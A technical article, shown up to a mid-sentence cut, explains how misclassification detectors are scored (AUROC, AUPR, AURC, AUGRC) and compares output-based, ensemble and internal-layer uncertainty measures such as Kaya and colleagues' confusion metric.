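# Whether uncertainty measures built from internal representations predict misclassification in neural networks

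## Classifiers, hidden representations and how error prediction is scored

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It also produces a probability for every class, and users commonly treat the highest probability as the network's confidence in its answer. Because networks can be confident and wrong, researchers have developed uncertainty measures, which are scores meant to be higher for predictions that are more likely to be mistaken, so that a person can check those predictions or a system can withhold them. Output-based measures use only the network's final scores or probabilities, while internal measures use the values the network computes before its output. The hypothesis behind internal measures is that these intermediate values contain signs of an error that are lost in the output.

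### From image to predicted class

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its path from pixels to answer is easy to follow. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as a vector $x$ of 784 brightness values. Between input and output lie the hidden layers, each 256 units wide. A hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each of the 256 results:

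$$h_\ell = \varphi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell), \qquad h_0 = x$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden representation of the image at layer $\ell$. A last matrix turns the final hidden representation into ten logits, raw scores $z_c$ with one for each digit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_c$. The temperature $T$ is a constant, normally 1. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

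Output-based measures use the logits or the probabilities. The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), here 0.844. Internal measures use one or more of the $h_\ell$, or the Jacobian of the network at the input. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describe how much each logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. A detector can also combine internal and output-based information. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) joins the activations of the last hidden layer to the sorted softmax probabilities, then trains a support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, on the combined vector to separate erroneous examples from correct ones.

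Hidden representations might contain information that the output lacks. The step from the 256 activations of the last hidden layer to the ten logits is linear, so those activations can change in at least 246 independent directions without changing any logit. Two images can therefore have identical outputs and quite different hidden representations. Only experiments can show whether the information lost in the output is related to errors.

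### Scoring a ranking

Misclassification detection is the task of ranking a classifier's predictions so that the wrong ones receive higher uncertainty than the right ones. An experimenter runs the classifier on labelled test inputs, marks each prediction as correct or wrong, and computes the uncertainty score for each without using the marks. Here are seven predictions, sorted from least to most uncertain:

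| Uncertainty | Prediction | Coverage: share accepted so far | Error rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | correct | 1/7 | 0 |
| 0.10 | correct | 2/7 | 0 |
| 0.20 | correct | 3/7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | wrong | 4/7 | 1/4 |
| 0.30 | correct | 5/7 | 1/5 |
| 0.60 | correct | 6/7 | 1/6 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 7/7 | 2/7 |

The usual score for error prediction is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so it can be computed by counting pairs. For example, two errors, with uncertainties of 0.70 and 0.25, and five correct predictions make ten pairs. The error at 0.70 ranks above all five correct predictions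 and the error at 0.25 ranks above three, so eight of the ten pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.8. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A tied pair counts as half. Ties are rare for probabilities but common for coarse scores. *B-CARE* (2026), a method for ranking the errors of models that classify the stance of a text, uses whole-number scores from −3 to 3. Ties would also be common for a measure that counts how many layers disagree with the output.

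When errors are rare, AUROC can be high even if most of the flagged predictions are correct. The precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, shows this. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. If we flag predictions from the bottom of the table up, the first flag catches an error, with precision 1, and the fourth catches the second error, with precision 2/4. The average of the two precisions is 0.75, which is the usual approximation to the area under the curve (AUPR). A random ranking has an AUPR of about the error rate, here 2/7 or 0.29.

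That moving baseline makes AUPR hard to compare between datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored MSP on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes:

| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR, errors as positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 |

AUPR is highest on CIFAR-100, where AUROC is lowest, largely because errors are common there. The order reverses when AUPR is compared with the random baseline, since it is roughly 28 times the baseline on MNIST and 3 times on CIFAR-100.

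The risk-coverage curve shows how the same ranking performs when a user discards the classifier's most uncertain predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, starting with the least uncertain, and selective risk is the error rate among them. These are the last two columns of the first table. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a CIFAR-100 network with MSP as the confidence score. The network misclassified about 29% of all inputs, but only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. A perfect ranking would have kept the risk at zero up to a coverage of 0.71.

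The area under this curve, AURC, summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines it as the plain average of the selective risks, which is 0.129 for the seven predictions. Even a perfect ranking of the same predictions would score 0.065, because the two errors are still included at full coverage. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable area and call the remainder, here 0.064, the excess AURC.

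*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the field's primary metric, since it covers both the errors a classifier makes and the ability of the score to find them. Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, showed that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. In the table, an error in the top row would add 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.59, to the sum of the last column, while an error in the bottom row adds only 1/7. On CIFAR-10, one score got a better AURC than a rival with both better accuracy and better ranking, because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

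Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the size of the whole test set instead of by the number accepted. It then depends only on AUROC and accuracy (acc):

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The seven predictions have an AUGRC of 0.082, half of it from imperfect ranking and half from the errors themselves. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC in a comparison of 13 confidence scores, the top three changed on five of six datasets. A narrow win under one metric is therefore weak evidence that a score is better. Researchers have not settled on one metric. *B-CARE* uses AUROC as its primary metric and also reports AUPR, AURC and excess AURC.

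### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, AUPR and AURC depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every uncertainty in the table does not change them. Calibration depends on the values themselves. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, for example.

A score can have either property without the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make them disastrous as medical advice but leave its AUROC at 0.91. Conversely, a score that gives each of the seven predictions an uncertainty of 2/7 matches the true error rate exactly but has an AUROC of 0.5. The MNIST network above is a milder example of the first case. It gave its wrong predictions an average probability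 of 86%, yet MSP still separated them from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.97.

Ranking metrics apply to a distance between hidden representations, but log-likelihood and the Brier score do not, because they take predicted probabilities as input and a distance is not a probability. Jaeger and colleagues add that anyone who only wants to filter out doubtful cases does not need a calibrated score and can choose a cutoff on validation data, for instance one that removes 20% of the inputs.

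Temperature scaling is a popular calibration method that picks the value of $T$ in the softmax after training. It never changes the predicted class, but because it acts on the logits, it can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum probability when there are three or more classes. For example, an input with logits 20, 18 and 0 and another with logits 20, 17 and 17 have maximum probabilities of 0.88 and 0.91 at $T=1$, but 0.73 and 0.69 at $T=2$.

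Studies disagree about whether temperature scaling improves ranking as well as calibration. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which compared 523 classifiers for the ImageNet photograph collection, found that it mostly improves both AUROC and calibration. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that it improved calibration but not ranking. In their experiments, methods that use richer features or combine several models improved ranking, which is some reason to think internal measures could help. Because temperature scaling may affect ranking, a fair output baseline may need its temperature tuned.

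### Why two networks' AUROCs are not comparable

Suppose a second network produces the same uncertainties on the same seven inputs, but also misclassifies the input with uncertainty 0.60. It has three errors and four correct predictions, and eleven of the twelve pairs are in the right order. Its AUROC is therefore 0.92, compared with 0.8 for the first network. The second network is strictly worse, but its AUROC is higher because its extra mistake was easy to detect. AURC, for which lower is better, worsens from 0.129 to 0.173.

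Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that each network's errors define a different detection problem, so AUROCs from different networks are not directly comparable. AUPR has the same problem and also depends on the error rate.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses language models' hidden states to catch faulty tool calls (requests to outside software), however, treats AUROC as reliable across models because it does not depend on how common errors are. Duplicating both errors in the table does leave AUROC at 0.8 (16 pairs out of 20). But two networks usually also differ in which inputs they get wrong, and that can change AUROC.

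A clean comparison of uncertainty measures uses the same predictions from one trained network. Methods that alter training, for example by adding dropout (random silencing of units) or a new loss function, change the network's errors as well as its uncertainty scores. Comparing these methods requires at least the accuracy of each network, or a metric that includes it, such as AURC or AUGRC.

### Where errors come from

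Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that receives only the temperature and so cannot tell a city from a forest when both are nearly equally warm, however long it trains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has failed to learn, because of too little data, an unsuitable structure or an unlucky training run. More data or a better model could remove it. The boundary between the two kinds depends on how the problem is posed. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In the temperature example, adding a photograph would let the classifier distinguish the city from the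 forest.

Aleatoric uncertainty limits how well any score can predict errors. For example, a network might classify 80 clear images correctly and get 10 right out of another 20 whose true labels are coin flips. The best possible score ranks the 20 ambiguous images above the 80 clear ones as likely errors, but does no better than chance within the 20. Its expected AUROC is 85/90, or about 0.94, and no measure built from the network's internal representations can raise it. Rabanser and Papernot include the same limit in a bound on the gap between a classifier's accuracy at a given coverage and that of a perfect ranking. One term of the bound is label noise, and another is ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong subset of inputs. A new uncertainty score on an unchanged network can reduce the ranking error but not the label noise.

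Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are much easier to define than to measure separately. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), machine learning uses the terms with several conflicting meanings. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual practice of distinguishing them by whether the uncertainty can be reduced. *Position* (2025) argues that the two cannot be separated exactly. It cites the finding that estimators designed for aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimators do, and that epistemic estimators predict disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. Whether a measure is labelled aleatoric or epistemic is therefore poor evidence of what it predicts. Misclassification detection does not require separating the two, since a wrong prediction counts as an error whatever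 caused it.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished predicting whether a classifier will be wrong on an input from out-of-distribution detection, which is recognising that an input comes from a different source than the training data. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A picture of an ape from a breed missing in the training data is unfamiliar, but the classifier may well label it correctly. A picture of a house number is also unfamiliar, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary picture of a bear for an ape, it makes an error on a familiar input, yet under the usual scoring for out-of-distribution detection, a measure scores better for rating that picture as normal.

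Success on one problem does not automatically carry over to the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did comparatively poorly at detecting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that researchers still mostly evaluate the two separately. Both literatures use AUROC, but with different labels. In out-of-distribution detection the label depends only on the input, so it is the same for every network, and Ashukha and colleagues accept comparisons between networks for that task. An internal measure based on distance from the training data measures unfamiliarity by construction, so a high AUROC for detecting house numbers does not show how it would rank the misread bear.

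## Uncertainty read from the output

Output-based measures cost almost nothing to compute, so an internal measure is worth its extra cost only if it predicts errors that they miss.

### Four scores from one prediction

Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the largest and second-largest probabilities for an input. The table gives four common scores for the earlier example, which has logits 4, 2 and 1 and probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Each score is written so that higher means more uncertain.

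| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | 0.156 |
| Predictive entropy | $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ | 0.524 |
| Top-two margin | $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$ | 0.270 |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_c z_c$ | −4 |

With two classes, the first three scores always rank inputs in the same order. With three or more, they can disagree. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP. The first is more uncertain by margin because its top two probabilities are closer, while the second is more uncertain by entropy (0.95 compared with 0.67) because its probability is more spread out.

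The maximum logit can't be computed from the probabilities because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit raises the maximum logit from 4 to 14 but leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Of the four scores, only the maximum logit depends on this overall level.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 how well it separated errors from correct predictions on MNIST, CIFAR and tasks outside vision. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.82 in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 0.89 in sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and 0.96 in labelling parts of speech in newspaper text. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure closely related to entropy and found its results highly correlated with those of MSP.

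### When softmax confidence works

Softmax confidence is often criticised for staying high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their MNIST network, the average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 91%, but MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to explain why softmax confidence is so useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when it has no obvious mechanism for doing so.

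Their explanation starts from the last layer. Ignoring the offset, the logit for class $i$ is the product of that class's weight vector $w_i$ and the last hidden representation $h$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. In trained networks, Pearce and colleagues found that the weight vectors have similar lengths and point in directions spread roughly evenly. With three classes and weight vectors of length 1, they would lie 120 degrees apart. Confidence then depends on the length and direction of $h$:

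- If $h$ has length 6 and points along one weight vector, the logits are 6, −3 and −3, and the MSP is above 0.999.
- If $h$ points the same way but has length 1, the MSP falls to 0.69. Shortening $h$ has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature.
- If $h$ has length 6 but points midway between two weight vectors, those two classes get a probability of 0.5 each.

Unfamiliar images tend to produce a short $h$ or one in an unusual direction. The network has learned features that distinguish its training classes, and unfamiliar images usually contain few of these features or combine them in ways that never occurred in training. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had visible features of digits.

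The arrangement of the weight vectors can also greatly affect how well softmax confidence identifies unfamiliar inputs, even when accuracy stays the same. In another experiment, the weight vectors were fixed in various positions and the rest of the network was trained on three classes of digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weight vectors were good at recognising pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

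Confidence stays high far from the training data in two situations. In the first, $h$ keeps its direction but grows, say from length 6 to length 60, which pushes the MSP even closer to 1. Multiplying the input by a large number has roughly this effect in many networks, so diagrams of two-dimensional data often show confidence rising with distance from the training data. Pearce and colleagues argue that such diagrams are a poor guide to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. In the second situation, which does occur with images, an unfamiliar picture shares features with a training class. In one of their examples, a network confused ankle boots with digits.

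These experiments concern unfamiliar images. When training classes overlap, a network learns to give ambiguous images low confidence, which makes ambiguous digits harder to separate from unfamiliar images such as pictures of clothing. The same low confidence helps with misclassification detection, because a classifier is likely to get ambiguous digits wrong, and low confidence on them improves the ranking of errors.

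### Learning which probability patterns precede errors

MSP, entropy and the margin depend only on the predicted probabilities, not on which classes receive them. A prediction of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog therefore gets the same scores as one of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for truck. If the network often confuses cats with dogs but rarely with trucks, the first prediction is more likely to be wrong.

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed a score that uses this information. It assigns a weight $d_{ij}$ to each pair of classes:

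$$s(x) = \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

If every pair of different classes has weight 1 and $d_{ii}=0$, the score is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, known as the Gini score, which treats all classes alike. Relative uncertainty instead learns the weights from labelled examples that the network did not train on. The aim is a low average score on correct predictions and a high one on wrong predictions. Dadalto and colleagues require the weights to be symmetric and non-negative, with a fixed limit on their overall size, and the best weights then have a closed form:

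$$d_{ij} \propto \max\Big(0,\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[p_i p_j \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}[p_i p_j \mid \text{correct}]\Big), \qquad i \neq j$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the network tends to divide its probability between them when it is wrong, but not when it is right.

Suppose the weight is 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and truck. A prediction of 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog scores $2 \times 1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, while 0.6 cat and 0.4 truck scores $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.096$. This score rates the first prediction as more uncertain, while MSP and entropy would rate the second as more uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the learned weights singled out cats and dogs, which the network often mistook for each other.

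The experiments measured the share of errors that a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. Lower is better. The table compares scores on two standard image-classification architectures, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, with and without tuning:

| Network and dataset | MSP | Gini, tuned | Relative uncertainty, tuned | Gini, untuned | Relative uncertainty, untuned |
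|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 24.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 34.9% | 32.7% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Tuned relative uncertainty missed fewer errors than MSP in all four cases. Most of that gain seems to come from the tuning, because the Gini score improved by a similar amount when tuned and, without tuning, was slightly better than relative uncertainty. The tuning chose a softmax temperature and the size of a small change to the input image before scoring. Computing that change requires the network's derivatives at the input, so the tuned scores do not always depend on the output alone. Dadalto and colleagues found, though, that leaving the image unchanged was usually close to optimal. They report similar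 AUROCs for all the methods, so the improvement was concentrated at strict thresholds.

Other experiments give better evidence for the learned weights. On ImageNet, without input changes, relative uncertainty missed 51.7% of errors and the Gini score missed 76.0%. Calibrating the network's temperature narrowed the gap, with relative uncertainty missing 53.0% and the Gini score 55.4%. On CIFAR-10 images with added distortions such as blur and noise, weights learned only from undistorted images still detected errors better than the Gini score.

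The output probabilities contain information about errors that entropy does not capture, though on CIFAR this information adds little once the temperature is well chosen for each score. An internal measure that predicts errors better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does not necessarily contain information missing from the output, since a better function of the same probabilities might have done as well.

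### Disagreement between several outputs

A second network can provide information that the first network's output lacks. In a deep ensemble, several networks with the same architecture start training from different random weights and see the data in different orders. Averaging their logits gives a joint prediction, from which a user can compute MSP or entropy as before. A more direct score is the share of the $M$ networks that choose a different class from the prediction $\hat y(x)$ under examination:

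$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m(x) \neq \hat y(x)]$$

With five networks this score has at most six values, so many inputs tie. Averaged probabilities provide a finer ranking.

Dadalto and colleagues also tested ensembles of five networks. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles missed 25.5% of errors with DenseNet-121 and 14.8% with ResNet-34, a clear improvement on MSP from one network. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble helped ResNet-34 (37.4%) but not DenseNet-121 (45.9%). Ensembles usually also change some predictions, so results like these can reflect both better uncertainty estimates and a different set of errors.

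Ensembles are expensive, since five networks take about five times the computation. They also work less well when all the networks begin as copies of one large pre-trained network, because the copies stay similar during further training. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, instead combine a large network with a much smaller one by adding their logits with separate weights:

$$z_{\text{duo}} = a\, z_{\text{large}} + b\, z_{\text{small}}$$

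They choose $a$ and $b$ to fit the combined probabilities to the true labels in the validation data as well as possible. If the small network is useless, $b$ can fall to zero, which leaves the large network as it was.

For example, suppose the large network has logits (4, 2, 1), with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$. If the small network also gives the first class the highest logit, with logits (3, 1, 0), the combined probability of the first class is 0.91. If the small network instead gives the second class the highest logit, with logits (1, 3, 0), the combined probability of the first class is 0.78. The predicted class is the same in both cases, but the disagreement makes the second prediction more uncertain.

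Zhou and colleagues tested such pairs only on image classification, using ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, wildlife photographs from camera traps, and shifted versions of two of these datasets. In one version of the method, the large network alone chose the class and the pair supplied only the uncertainty, so the errors to be detected stayed the same. Error-detection AUROC still rose clearly, even with small networks that added very little computation. The large networks already had tuned temperatures, so calibration alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

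A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved partway through a training run. Comparing the predictions of several checkpoints measures disagreement without the compute needed to train several networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) combines the predictions of checkpoints from one run and withholds predictions that were unstable. The method requires no change to the architecture or loss function, and Rabanser reports that it matched or exceeded the best existing methods for withholding doubtful predictions. Zhou and colleagues point out that running several checkpoints on each new input still takes about as much compute as running an ensemble of the same size. Checkpoints from one run also cover a smaller range of solutions than separately trained networks.

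### Why a matching error rate is not enough

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds. The two networks in a pair disagreed on about the same share of test images as each got wrong. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. A user can therefore estimate a network's error rate without labels for the test data.

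Two networks can disagree as often as each one errs and still agree on many of the images they get wrong. Suppose that networks A and B each misclassify 10 of 100 images. They make the same mistake on five images, and each makes five more mistakes on images that the other gets right. They disagree on 10 images, which matches the error rate, but only five of those are errors by A. The networks agree on A's other five errors because B makes the same mistakes. Disagreement therefore predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.72.

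Jiang and colleagues proved that if the ensemble is calibrated, disagreement equals the error rate on average over training runs. But this equality need not help predict which individual images a network misclassifies. Suppose that, for each of ten images, 80% of all possible training runs produce a network that answers cat and 20% produce one that answers dog. Two random networks disagree on any of these images with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the ensemble is calibrated, eight of the images are cats and two are dogs. A random network is wrong on each cat with probability 0.2 and on each dog with probability 0.8, so its average error rate is also 0.32. Because the disagreement is the same for all ten images, it cannot identify the two dogs that most networks misclassify.

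Real networks follow this pattern to some extent. Jiang and colleagues found that many images had more disagreement than error and many others had more error than disagreement, and these differences roughly cancelled in the total. This ruled out the possibility that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they guess at random, because disagreement would then match error on each image.

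The match between disagreement and error rates can also fail when the data changes. Pre-trained networks that had learned to classify objects in photographs got 67% of cartoon images wrong but disagreed on only 21%. A typical network therefore shared at least two-thirds of its errors with its partner, and disagreement could not detect those. Results from Zhou and colleagues show that disagreement is still useful for ranking errors when networks make different mistakes, but testing this requires scoring individual predictions.

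### Can the output contain less than the hidden layers?

The general argument for internal measures is that a network computes its output from its hidden representations. A detector given a hidden representation can therefore run the rest of the network and compute any score based on the output probabilities. So the best possible score based on the hidden representation is at least as good as the best possible score based on the output.

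Information theory states the same point as a chain of inequalities. Let $E$ be 1 if the network's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The mutual information $I(E;v)$ measures how much knowing $v$ reduces uncertainty about $E$, on average. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and no randomness at prediction time,

$$I(E;p) \le I(E;z) \le I(E;h_L) \le \dots \le I(E;h_1) \le I(E;x)$$

In architectures where some connections skip layers, each $h_\ell$ has to include everything that later layers receive.

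The last inequality shows the limits of this argument. The raw pixels contain at least as much information about errors as any hidden layer, but a simple formula applied to pixel values is unlikely to predict errors well, because information can be present in a form that is very hard to use.

An internal score summarizes the hidden representation and may lose more information than the output does. Suppose 100 predictions have identical probabilities and 10 of them are wrong. No score based on those probabilities can rank the errors above the correct predictions. If one hidden unit is active for 8 of the 10 errors and only 12 of the 90 correct predictions, using its activity as the score gives an AUROC of 0.83. Another unit in the same layer might be unrelated to errors and give an AUROC of 0.5. The inequalities don't guarantee that a useful unit exists or that a given measure would find it.

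Dadalto and colleagues trained a small network to detect errors from hidden representations, using the same labelled examples as for relative uncertainty. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-121, the detector missed 78.4% of errors, compared with 45.1% for MSP, and it was also worse than MSP in the other three cases. The hidden representations contained all the information needed to compute MSP, but the detector did not learn to use it well.

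The argument also doesn't establish how much extra information the hidden representation contains about errors. It could contain none, for instance if images with the same output differ in their hidden representations only in details unrelated to errors, such as background colour.

In a related measurement, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on one of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884. A score based on how common the last hidden representation was in the training data reached 0.926, so that layer contained some usable information that entropy missed. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score mainly to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same last hidden representation and no score based on that layer can separate them. This assumes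 that their score was close to the best possible for the layer. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to five other datasets, entropy alone averaged 0.995, so using the hidden layer could add at most half a point.

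## Disagreement between layers

Hidden representations contain at least as much information about errors as the output does, but a detector needs a practical way to extract it. One option is to predict a class from each layer and compare these predictions with the network's final one. This resembles comparing the members of an ensemble, except that all the predictions come from one network.

### Attaching classifiers to hidden layers

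An internal classifier is a small classifier that turns a hidden layer's activations into a probability for each class. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached six internal classifiers to each of four standard image networks, at the layers where the network had completed about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation.

Each internal classifier first shrinks the layer's activations by pooling, which replaces blocks of neighbouring values with a mixture of their maximum and their average. A single layer of learned weights and a softmax then produce the probabilities. Kaya and colleagues kept the classifiers simple so that their predictions would reflect what the network had already computed rather than extra processing of their own.

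They trained the internal classifiers in two ways:

- **Frozen training** keeps the original network's weights fixed and trains only the internal classifiers. The final predictions stay exactly the same.
- **Joint training** trains the whole network from scratch to make all seven predictions accurate. It minimises $L_{\text{final}} + \sum_i \tau_i L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss of internal classifier $i$. The weight $\tau_i$ starts at 0.01 and rises to the share of computation completed at that layer, so early classifiers count less.

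Joint training gives more accurate internal classifiers than frozen training. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the VGG-16 network was 58.6% accurate. Its best internal classifier reached 59.3% with frozen training and 63.1% with joint training. Frozen training is better for testing an uncertainty score, though, because it doesn't change the errors the score is meant to detect.

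### Right midway, wrong at the end

Kaya and colleagues use the term "overthinking" for cases where an internal classifier is correct before the final layer. The later layers then either waste computation, if the final prediction is also correct, or turn a correct prediction into an error.

The table shows where VGG-16, with frozen training, first gave the correct class for each Tiny ImageNet test image:

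| First correct classifier | Share of all images | Share of all images where the final prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Internal 2 | 15% | 4% |
| Internal 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Internal 4 | 6% | 2% |
| Internal 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Internal 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 4% | – |
| None | 25% | 25% |

The network misclassified 41% of the images. In about two-fifths of these errors, or 16% of all images, an internal classifier had already given the right answer. This share was as high as half in some of the other networks and datasets.

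Some of this overlap could be luck, because six extra predictions give six extra chances to be right. With Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, six independent random guesses would include the correct class only 3% of the time, so luck of this kind can't explain that result. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, they would include it 47% of the time. The networks misclassified 6 to 9% of CIFAR-10 images, and an internal classifier had been right on roughly half of those errors (about 4% of all images), which is close to the rate expected from guessing. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weaker evidence that the later layers discarded a correct answer.

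A clearer case is a VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor, so that it labelled almost any image with a small white square in one corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time. Accuracy then fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output. The early layers still processed the object in the picture, and the later layers replaced its class with the attacker's.

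The cause of disagreement is less certain for ordinary images. Kaya and colleagues found 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only the first internal classifier got right. In one, the first classifier relied on the overall shape of a banana, while the final classifier relied on its exposed tip and predicted "ice cream". Kaya and colleagues hypothesize, based on selected examples, that such images contain confusing details, sometimes from more than one class.

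### The confusion metric

If errors often follow a change of class inside the network, the amount of change might predict errors. The confusion metric of Kaya and colleagues compares the final probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $p_i$ from each of the $N$ internal classifiers:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p(x) - p_i(x) \rVert_1$$

The $L_1$ distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all classes. It is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for completely opposed ones. The following example has two classes and three internal classifiers:

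| Input | Internal 1 | Internal 2 | Internal 3 | Final | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.0 |
| B | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

Inputs A and B have the same final output, so MSP and every other output-based measure give them the same score. A has higher confusion because its first internal classifier favoured the other class and its second favoured the final class only weakly. Input C has the lowest confusion even though no layer clearly favours either class. Because confusion depends on change between layers, it can miss uncertainty that is present at every layer. A user would probably want to combine it with MSP.

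Kaya and colleagues then normalise the score with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of confusion on the training images:

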